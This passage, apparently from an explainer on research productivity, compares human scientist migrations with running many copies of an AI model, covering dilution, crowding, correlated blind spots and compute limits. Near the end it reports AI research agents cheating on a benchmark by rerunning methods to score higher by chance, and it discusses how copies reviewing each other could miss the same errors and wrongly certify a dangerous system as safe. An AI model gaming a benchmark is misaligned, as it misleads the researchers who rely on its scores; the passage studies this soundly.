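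Soviet mathematics may also have helped physicists or engineers. Borjas and Doran doubt that it helped much, because in 2007 only 0.07% of other fields' citations to mathematics went to Soviet work. That figure is probably too low, because they matched only 16% of Soviet papers from the late 1980s to their citation database, compared with 59% of American ones. The figure also excludes what the émigrés wrote after they moved, and any American work that drew on their ideas.

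### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

An earlier migration of scientists makes a useful comparison, because inventors don't compete for a fixed number of patents the way mathematicians compete for journal pages. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced 93 chemists who lost university posts in Germany and Austria, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

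Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of patents in which these émigrés were active with 106 classes in which only other German chemists were. After 1933, patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own, rose by 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the others. The émigrés might have picked subjects that were about to boom, so Moser and colleagues also estimated the increase using the subjects in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, and got 71%.

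These percentages are implausibly large. An increase of 31% is about 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes. Even allowing for the many patents that belong to more than one class, that is roughly 3,000 extra patents a year, or more than 100 for each of the 26 émigrés. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors represent a larger migration, and they found 34 younger chemists who also moved to the United States. Even so, 60 people are unlikely to have had such a large effect. The émigrés' classes were also somewhat newer than the others and might have grown faster anyway. When Moser and colleagues allowed for earlier trends in each class, the estimates became much less precise.

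The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, and the data on individual inventors are more informative. Americans who were already patenting in the émigrés' fields before 1933 did not patent more after the émigrés arrived, and may have patented slightly less. The growth came from people new to these fields, three-quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré were especially productive. They had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, though many were probably just starting their careers.

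Other studies suggest that excellent scientists help their students and collaborators more than they help other colleagues. Borjas and Doran cite two studies by Fabian Waldinger of the scientists who remained in Germany. Doctoral students whose professors had been forced out did worse, but the professors' former colleagues did not. A third study found that when a star scientist dies, the co-authors become much less productive. In mathematics too, the émigrés' students and co-authors seem to have done best after 1992.

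The main difference between the two migrations is that American companies could hire more chemists and patent what they invented, while mathematics departments hardly grew. If that explains the different results, adding able researchers, whether people or AI copies, will achieve much more where jobs, equipment and outlets for their work can expand with them.

Part of the difference may also come from whom the studies counted. Borjas and Doran's totals include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. They leave out everyone who entered mathematics later, including the émigrés' most successful students, while new entrants accounted for nearly all the growth in chemistry. The largest gains in chemistry came in the 1950s and early 1960s, about 20 to 30 years after the first dismissals, but the mathematics data end in 2008, only 16 years after 1992.

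## What copying a capable AI model removes

The Soviet émigrés were far more productive than the average American mathematician, but only 336 of them moved to the United States. Few fields can find even that many excellent recruits at short notice. A company with a capable AI model can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same skills because they share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do.

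Copying an AI model removes dilution, because no copy is weaker than the ones already running. Crowding and harder problems remain, and no copy is better than the model the company started with.

### How copying differs from hiring

An employer who hires more human researchers has to select them, train them and take them from other work. A company that copies an AI model has to select and train it only once. The company can also watch the model do research before deciding to run more copies, while a university has to judge thousands of applicants from grades and references.

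Copying a model could greatly reduce the training computation needed per researcher. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI company whose model takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. The company runs the equivalent of 10 million researchers at human speed, so training comes to about 10^21 operations for each one. They put the computation in a human lifetime at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much.

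Copying a model also takes nobody out of a classroom or another job, whereas NASA hired most of its engineers away from other employers. The copies do, however, use computer chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers.

The next copy is always exactly as able as the average one. If each copy has ability a, then N copies supply N × a of effective research labour, and the equation for new knowledge becomes

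new knowledge = A^φ × (N × a)^λ.

Dividing by N gives

output per copy = A^φ × a^λ × N^(λ−1).

Average ability, a, does not change as N grows, so only crowding and the state of knowledge can lower output per copy. In the numerical example that introduced the three causes, a field doubled its headcount but made only 16% more discoveries. If average ability had stayed constant, with all else the same, it would have made 37% more.

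### A hundredfold expansion

The difference between hiring and copying grows with the size of the expansion. Suppose a country expands its research workforce from 0.1% to 10% of a fixed population, always recruiting the most able people left, and ability follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 2. Effective research labour is proportional to headcount raised to the power 1 − 1/θ, so it rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, while average ability falls by 90%. If the country instead reached 100 times its original workforce by running copies of a model as able as the average original researcher, effective research labour would rise by a factor of 100.

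Crowding then reduces both gains. With a λ of 0.5, output rises 3.2-fold with human recruits and tenfold with copies. The table shows how the result depends on the distribution of human ability.

| Source of a hundredfold expansion | Increase in effective research labour | Increase in output if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, θ = 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| People, θ = 2 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
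| People, θ = 3 | 22-fold | 4.6-fold |
| People, θ = 5 | 40-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Copies | 100-fold | 10-fold |

Crowding cancels much of the benefit of copying. When θ is 2, the copies supply ten times as much effective research labour as the human recruits but produce only about three times as much output. Even the copies produce far less than a hundred times the original output.

The human rows assume that recruiters rank everyone correctly, so they are close to a worst case. The comparison also leaves the stock of knowledge unchanged and uses the same λ for people and copies.

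A single value of λ also probably cannot describe such a large expansion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises forecasts in which every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If crowding gets worse as numbers grow, both columns of output are too high for very large workforces, and the figure for copies is probably more overstated because copies supply more effective research labour.

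### Correcting the crowding exponent

Anyone forecasting what copies will produce has to start from data on people, and those data may include dilution. Suppose an economist compares research output with headcount and finds that output rises in proportion to headcount to the power 0.4. It is tempting to use 0.4 as λ. But if average ability was falling as the workforce grew, the measured exponent combines crowding and dilution:

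measured exponent = λ × (1 − 1/θ).

If θ is 3, a measured exponent of 0.4 implies a λ of 0.6. A hundredfold increase in copies would then raise output about 16-fold, compared with 6.3-fold if λ were 0.4.

Some forecasters think a λ of 0.4 is implausibly low, because it implies that 1,000 average researchers working in parallel achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast. With a λ of 0.6, they would match one working 63 times as fast. Dilution is one reason headcount data could give a low exponent even if researchers don't obstruct each other much.

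The correction can't be arbitrarily large. With a θ of 1.5, a measured 0.4 would imply a λ of 1.2, which means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. That is possible in a young field, but in a large one it would cast doubt on such severe dilution.

The formula also assumes that headcount grew only because a larger share of the population did research. But Ekerdt and Wu found that the number of US researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose only 2.3-fold. With a θ of 3, the rising share would have lowered average ability by 25%, so effective research labour would have risen 4.5-fold. A measured exponent of 0.4 would then imply a λ of only 0.47.

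An estimate of the fall in ability can replace the assumption about θ. The general correction is

λ = measured exponent × ln(growth in headcount) / ln(growth in effective research labour),

where both kinds of growth are multiples, such as 6 for a sixfold rise. If average ability halved while headcount rose sixfold, as Ekerdt and Wu's estimates roughly imply, effective research labour tripled. A measured 0.4 then implies a λ of 0.65. The gap between 0.47 and 0.65 shows how much the correction depends on the disputed size of the fall in ability.

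No correction is needed if the research share was constant, if recruiters chose roughly at random, or if the economist had already adjusted headcount for ability. When the newcomers are better than the incumbents, as in American mathematics after 1992, effective research labour grows faster than headcount, so the measured exponent is higher than λ rather than lower.

Even a corrected λ applies to human researchers, who differ in training and outlook. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would make their λ lower.

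### Replacing a whole staff with the best researcher

Copying could also raise average ability if the model is better than the people it joins or replaces. Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster AI research would go if copies as good as the best researchers did all of it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
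| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire in a rapid expansion | Level of the world's 100 best |

All three companies have the same total amount of computing. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year of work by copies that are 50 times as fast as people.

NormalCorp is an example of dilution. It has a core of about 300 experienced people and employs perhaps 200 of the thousand best people in the field. Most of its other staff are more like typical technology company employees, because it hired them in a hurry.

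Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of a year or less. They see no particular reason why improvements in labour should matter much less than equivalent reductions, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. To allow for crowding, they made the second increase in staff much larger than the first. Going from 800 to 4,000 people with an exponent of 0.7 roughly triples output, as does going from 4,000 to 200,000 with an exponent of 0.3.

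The 20-fold figure combines the effects of more researchers, faster work and higher ability, with no separate figure for ability. The thought experiment appeals to intuition and includes no data on companies that changed their staff in this way. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas.

They acknowledge that the comparison of ability is imperfect, because going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp removes the best researchers and leaves the median roughly unchanged, whereas going to AutomatedCorp raises the median enormously but hardly improves on the best. If a few excellent people already decide which experiments everyone else runs, losing them would do great harm, while gaining thousands more like them might help much less.

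A survey of researchers at AI companies, done for the 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress AI 2027, suggests how large this difference could be. Forecasters have used it to estimate that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would be 6.25 times as productive as one staffed entirely by median researchers, but only 2.5 times as productive as a real company, which already has some top researchers. The smaller number applies to a company that replaces its existing staff with copies. Since 6.25 is exactly 2.5 squared, somebody may have calculated one number from the other without measuring both.

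### How much better the best researchers are

Forecasters also disagree about how ability affects progress, which makes their numbers hard to compare. The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland, focuses on research judgement in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group calls this "research taste" and includes skill at learning from experiments.

In the model, research judgement is lognormally distributed with a log standard deviation of 0.42, so a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. Average judgement is 1.09 times the median, so replacing everyone with copies of the 99.9th-percentile researcher would raise the average 3.4-fold.

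The evidence for this spread is thin. The AI Futures Project describes many of the model's parameters as intuitive guesses. A survey with 12 responses somewhat supported the lognormal shape, because the gain in judgement per standard deviation was about the same near the top as over the whole upper half. The developers treat that result with great caution.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers". Their paper for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, is about a period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI software.

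The figures 30 and 3.7 can't be compared directly, because the first counts average researchers and the second measures judgement. In the AI Futures Model, judgement multiplies the value of every experiment, so 3.7 times the judgement means 3.7 times the progress from the same experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, extra researchers get in each other's way and share a fixed amount of computing power, so their median assumptions imply that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3. Having 30 times as many average researchers would therefore make progress only 2.8 times as fast. Making it 3.7 times as fast would take 78 times as many.

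The two sets of forecasters disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about where ability belongs in the equation. The three-cause equation treats one researcher with an ability of 2 as equivalent to two researchers with an ability of 1, so crowding reduces the benefit of higher ability just as it reduces the benefit of more researchers. But if good judgement improves every experiment a company runs, crowding should reduce its benefit much less, and the equation understates the value of copying someone with excellent judgement.

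Differences in pay can exaggerate differences in ability. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and possibly more than a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. But a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people cannot replace a stronger one. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect.

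Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something useful from two. The company may pay a huge premium for the superstar, because hiring more very good researchers would mostly yield the same two insights. But replacing a very good researcher with a copy of the superstar would yield only 50% more insights.

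Pay may also understate how much the best researchers contribute, as it may in Ekerdt and Wu's wage data. A researcher paid a hundred times the average could be slightly more able than average or much more able, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly.

### Forecasts that copy researchers of equal ability

Davidson and Houlden's main calculation doesn't depend on how good the best researchers are. They suppose a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each working 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold and leaves average ability unchanged.

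Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 and assume that research labour accounts for half of progress in AI software, with computing power for experiments accounting for the rest. Under these assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Having researchers who work 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because a single faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. Together, the two changes make software progress 15 times as fast. After considering other methods, they settled on a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for their value of λ.

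*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five researchers at AI companies about what would happen if digital copies with the same skills replaced each employee. Their estimates of the increase in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the increase separately, the mean rose to 14. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from only five people and evidently depended on how the interviewers asked the question.

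Dilution could affect this forecast through another parameter, r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating once AI systems do the research. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They make five adjustments, for things such as limited computing power, and arrive at 1.2. None of these adjustments accounts for changes in researchers' average ability.

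If computer vision had grown by recruiting further down a Pareto distribution with a θ of 3, the 1.4 would become 2.1. Applying the later adjustments in the same proportions would raise the final figure from 1.2 to 1.8. Davidson and Houlden's range extends from a third of the median to three times it. With a median of 1.8 and a range with the same ratios to the median, the probability that progress accelerates would rise from 58% to 77%.

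But it is far from certain that computer vision was diluted. As the field became fashionable and well paid, it may have attracted more capable people, just as higher research pay attracted Carla from finance. In that case, the estimate needs to come down instead. Test scores or early career records for people who entered the field at different times would help settle the question.

### Where abundant talent would go

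Cheap copies of an able researcher could also change which problems researchers work on. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a simple economic model with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, while geniuses can create new knowledge at a cost that rises with its distance from what is already known.

When geniuses are scarce, they should work mainly on questions at the boundaries of a field rather than on questions midway between known answers. Suppose engineers know the strength of an alloy at 10% and 20% nickel. A routine worker can use those results to make a reasonable estimate for 15%, but the results are much less helpful for estimating the strength at 40%. A genius is therefore more useful for the 40% question.

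When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses at first specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, genius stops being scarce, so it becomes worth using on questions that previously went to routine workers. Extra copies would not be weaker researchers, as extra human recruits are, but each may still add less value because the most valuable questions already have a genius working on them.

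### Which ability the company copies

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that copying will help much. Each copy is only as able as the original model, so if the model is a worse researcher than the average person, the company gets many below-average researchers.

In a large expansion, copies with a low level of ability may still be good enough, because human recruits would also be weaker than the existing staff. Each copy only has to be as able as the person the company would otherwise have hired. The table shows the ability this requires, as a percentage of the original researchers' average, again assuming that recruiters select people perfectly.

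| Size of expansion | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 41% | 59% |
| Tenfold | 24% | 40% |
| Hundredfold | 9% | 21% |

Adding copies that are weaker than the human staff lowers the workforce's average ability. If a company has 100 people with an ability of 10 and adds 900 copies with an ability of 5, the average falls to 5.5. But the average cannot fall below 5 however many copies the company adds, whereas the average ability of human recruits from a fixed population would keep falling as it hired more.

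These calculations treat ability as a single quantity that adds up, which is the weakest part of the case for copying. A model can be excellent at one part of research and poor at another. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* therefore distinguishes a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human coder on AI research tasks but works faster and more cheaply, from a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher. It forecasts that the coder alone would make progress in AI algorithms five times as fast.

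Greenblatt similarly conceded, in a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, that the first AI systems to fully automate AI research might be less generally smart than people, worse at noticing patterns and less flexible. They might compensate with speed, vast knowledge and better coordination. Copying them would multiply their weaknesses along with their strengths, though he added that further research might remove these weaknesses.

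If research judgement has a log standard deviation of 0.42, as the AI Futures Model assumes, an AI model with the median researcher's judgement would raise average judgement by only 12% if it replaced everyone with less. A model at the 99.9th percentile would more than triple the average. There is some evidence that current models exceed the median researcher's judgement on some tasks. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic found that evaluators preferred the next research step proposed by its Mythos model to the human researcher's in 60% of cases.

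If a model is good at coding but has poor judgement, a company can use copies of it to run experiments that people choose. Suppose the company can then run ten times as many experiments. Its best researchers may not have time to choose them all carefully, so it will need more people with good judgement. It will have to recruit them from further down the distribution of ability, and dilution will return in the work that still depends on people.

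## Why the thousandth AI copy may still add less than the first

All copies of a model have the same ability, but the thousandth can still add much less than the first. It may have the same ideas as the copies before it, and it has to share computing power with them. It is also bad at the same things, so it can't help with a task the others can't do.

### Copies that fail on the same problems

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a field, each with a 20% chance per attempt, and can never solve the rest. One attempt at every problem solves 12% of them. If k copies each attempt every problem, the share that at least one of them solves is

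0.6 × (1 − 0.8^k).

The table compares this with researchers who each have a 12% chance on every problem, whether or not the others succeed.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved by copies | Solved by independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 32% |
| 10 | 54% | 72% |
| 100 | 60% | almost 100% |

Both groups have the same average ability, but the copies all fail on the same 40% of problems. Going from one attempt to ten multiplies the copies' output by 4.5, which corresponds to a crowding exponent λ of 0.65. Going from ten to a hundred adds only 12%, a λ of 0.05.

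In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts by models much weaker than today's. One model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. Automatic tests identified which attempts had worked. On mathematics problems without such a check, the usual ways of picking the right answer, such as majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

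A company can avoid this waste by giving each copy a different problem, if there are enough problems worth solving. But copies that choose for themselves tend to make the same choices. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a research topic. Only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

If a model had 200 ideas and each copy proposed one, with every idea equally likely, the first 200 copies would propose about 126 different ideas. The next 200 would add about 47. The thousandth copy would have less than a 1% chance of proposing anything new.

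AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, show the same tendency. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. They had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven kinds of method and measured variety by entropy, which is 3.2 bits if all nine agents use different methods, 1.6 bits if they split evenly among three, and zero if they all use the same one. When the agents chose their own directions, entropy soon fell sharply as they concentrated on a few methods, such as having a model learn from its own output.

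In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 as agents to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. Most of the agents' methods were similar. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents could read each other's findings in a shared forum, so some may have switched to whatever was scoring well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point to another cause, that everyone reads the same papers. Both causes also affect human researchers.

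Shared blind spots do more harm when copies check each other's work. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If three reviewers miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the errors it misses are ones no copy can catch, about 5% of all errors will get past them, whether there are three copies or three hundred.

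*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could convince a company that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. The agents share weights, training processes and data, so their mistakes are correlated, and anyone who treats their results as independent evidence will be too confident. The paper acknowledges that human researchers share biases too.

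Mistakes can also spread when one result builds on another. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Software that checks formal proofs helps because it can catch errors the model tends to miss. Most fields have nothing equivalent and must rely on experiments, which are slower.

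### Making the copies differ

One remedy is to give each copy its own research direction, as Wen and colleagues did with the nine agents in another run of their experiment. These agents kept exploring a wider range of methods, improved faster and ended with better results. After five days, their best method had closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had closed 23% after a week of tuning existing methods.

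Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

Several things could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues let their agents abandon the assigned idea after a fair try, so the agents may have drifted back to the standard method. The agents were also working on well-studied failures, for which the standard method may already be close to the best. In these runs, the variety of ideas was not clearly related to the rate of improvement. Wen and colleagues compared only one team with another, so luck may account for some of their result. Assigned directions are probably most useful on problems where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

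Rejecting unoriginal ideas is a more forceful remedy. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject any method that wasn't novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so on this measure the copies were no less original than people even without the filter. In a later test, the more novel method did much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

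Varying the prompt is a less expensive way to make copies differ. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed one model different summaries of papers to get a wider range of research proposals. A new prompt can change which idea a copy tries first and may let it solve a few problems that had seemed beyond it, but it can't supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks.

Different models may fail on different problems. Suppose a company has a model that can solve 60% of problems and adds a different model that can also solve 60%. If the two models' abilities are unrelated, together they can solve 84%. If they can solve exactly the same problems, the total stays at 60%. Real models are somewhere in between. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong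 answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Mixing models for variety can also lower average quality. A company that already runs the best available model has to add a weaker one, just as a growing laboratory has to hire weaker people. But the company knows how much weaker the second model is and can use it only where it helps.

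Copies can also avoid repeating each other's work by sharing what they find. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, agents with a shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 17.1% for agents without one. Removing the survey of earlier research made a larger difference, lowering the result from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the survey probably encouraged the agents to converge. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that shared knowledge is worth some similarity between copies.

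### Sharing a fixed computing budget

Copies need computing power to run, and more of it for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month. Ten copies could run ten each, and a hundred could run one each. With a thousand copies there are still only 100 experiments to share, so most copies can only read, plan and analyse other copies' results.

How much the extra copies add depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both measured as multiples of their starting levels. If the two are fairly poor substitutes, output might be

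2LK / (L + K).

In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. With K fixed at 1, ten times as many copies multiply output by 1.8, and a thousand times as many multiply it by almost 2, which is the limit however many copies are added. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, a thousand times as many copies would make progress eight times as fast.

Ekerdt's separate work on the American economy suggests that research labour and other inputs, such as equipment, are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Ekerdt estimates that growth in these other inputs accounts for at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. They grew much faster than the number of researchers, so the average researcher had more and more equipment as the workforce grew, while AI copies on a fixed budget would each have less and less as their number grew.

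AI companies' budgets have not been fixed so far. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI) values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth a day, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day. A year of monthly doublings would multiply total use by 4,096, which no supply of chips could support for long. At some point, running more agents for one researcher must leave fewer chips for another's agents, for experiments or for paying customers.

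AI labour is already cheap compared with human labour. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on each agent's model use and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. But each method an agent proposed also needed up to half an hour of training on an H200, a powerful AI chip, and the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only during work that lasts days. A test that took three days instead of half an hour would use 144 times as much chip time, so the chip time for 150 half-hour tests would cover only one three-day test.

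A company with a fixed budget can also run more copies by letting each one think for less time, or by using a cheaper model for the extra workers. The company then chooses how good the added copies are, whereas an employer expanding a human workforce has to hire whoever is left.

Suppose a company can use a strong model that solves 20% of problems at $10 an attempt, or a cheap model that solves 3% at $1 an attempt. If the cheap model has a 3% chance on every problem, ten attempts solve 26% of problems for the same $10. But it may instead have a 30% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 3%, but ten attempts solve fewer than 10% of problems. The company therefore needs to know how the cheap model's failures are spread across problems, as well as how often it fails.

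Cheap copies are the better buy for some tasks. In the 2024 experiments on software problems, five attempts by a cheap model cost less and solved more than one attempt by the best models of the time. Chen and colleagues used cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents to survey the literature and Opus 4.8 agents to design and test the methods. NASA had similarly left routine work to contractors.

Good judgement can make limited computing for experiments go further. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this by giving models and human experts the same eight research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempts with less than half as much computing for experiments, which made it 2.3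 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

On these figures, a laboratory that let the model design its experiments could get as much from 1,000 chip-hours as an expert would from 2,300. One copy may provide most of that gain. If the other copies would choose the same experiments, a thousand copies would get no more from those chip-hours than one.

### What the copies are bad at

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates differed by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

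A human team with a gap like this can hire a specialist. Another copy of the model may help, depending on why the first one failed. If each attempt at the serving code has an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 76% of the time. But if the model always succeeds at the same quarter of tasks and always fails at the rest, adding copies leaves the success rate at 25%. Both cases give a single copy the same average success rate, so we can't tell from that average whether more copies would help.

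The tasks that copies can't do then limit how much faster research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which copies can do 80 and people must do the other 20. If the copies' share divides perfectly among them, ten copies finish it in 8 hours, so the project takes 28 hours and runs 3.6 times as fast. A hundred copies make it 4.8 times as fast, and a thousand make it 5.0 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

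The Rundown AI gives two figures that fit this pattern, though they come from different companies. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Hours of running time are also a poor measure of useful work.

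Research judgement may be one of the tasks that hold progress back. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs in which experienced researchers had strongly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected by chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

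With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that answered different research questions. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might have improved both scores.

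If the 60% figure is accurate, whether more copies would help again depends on how similar they are. A majority vote of 101 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right 98% of the time. But if 101 copies always agree, their vote will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy's.

These results need not conflict with the experiments in which Opus 5.5 outperformed experts, because the two tests measure different parts of research judgement. Sherburn gave the model a problem and measured how well it designed experiments to solve it. Baig and colleagues asked which proposals were worth pursuing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

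*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the difficulty somewhat differently, finding that models matched researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, which had access only to literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Because the test scores models on how well they predict what people will do, a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

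In interviews, OpenAI's own researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between people and agents may therefore be closing.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that copies can already compete with good researchers at coming up with methods. They gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours to propose fixes for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20% for the people.

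The comparison favours the agents, however, because they could try one method after another, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of about 150 scores also favours the agents. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the luckiest would on average have scored more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for deception, and the best methods for all ten failures also worked on tests that the agents had never seen. But the comparison mainly shows what many quick attempts can achieve when a benchmark can score each one.

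When a benchmark decides which method wins, extra copies also provide more chances to find its flaws. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the winning methods they reported involved cheating, but they had a second model checking the agents' code, and they noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

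## Whether the remaining problems get worse as AI researchers multiply

A company can stop its copies from repeating each other's work by giving each one a different problem, but it may run short of good problems. If researchers start with the most valuable problems within reach, a larger workforce has to move on to less valuable ones, even if every researcher is equally able.

The arithmetic is the same as for recruiting people from the top down. Suppose a field has a long, fixed list of problems, each taking one researcher a year, and the share worth more than v is proportional to v^(−θ). The total value of the best problems is then proportional to their number raised to the power 1 − 1/θ. If θ is 2, working on 100 times as many problems produces only 10 times the value, because the average value of a problem falls by 90%. Copying a model would then keep the quality of researchers from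 falling, but the average value of the problems they work on would still fall.

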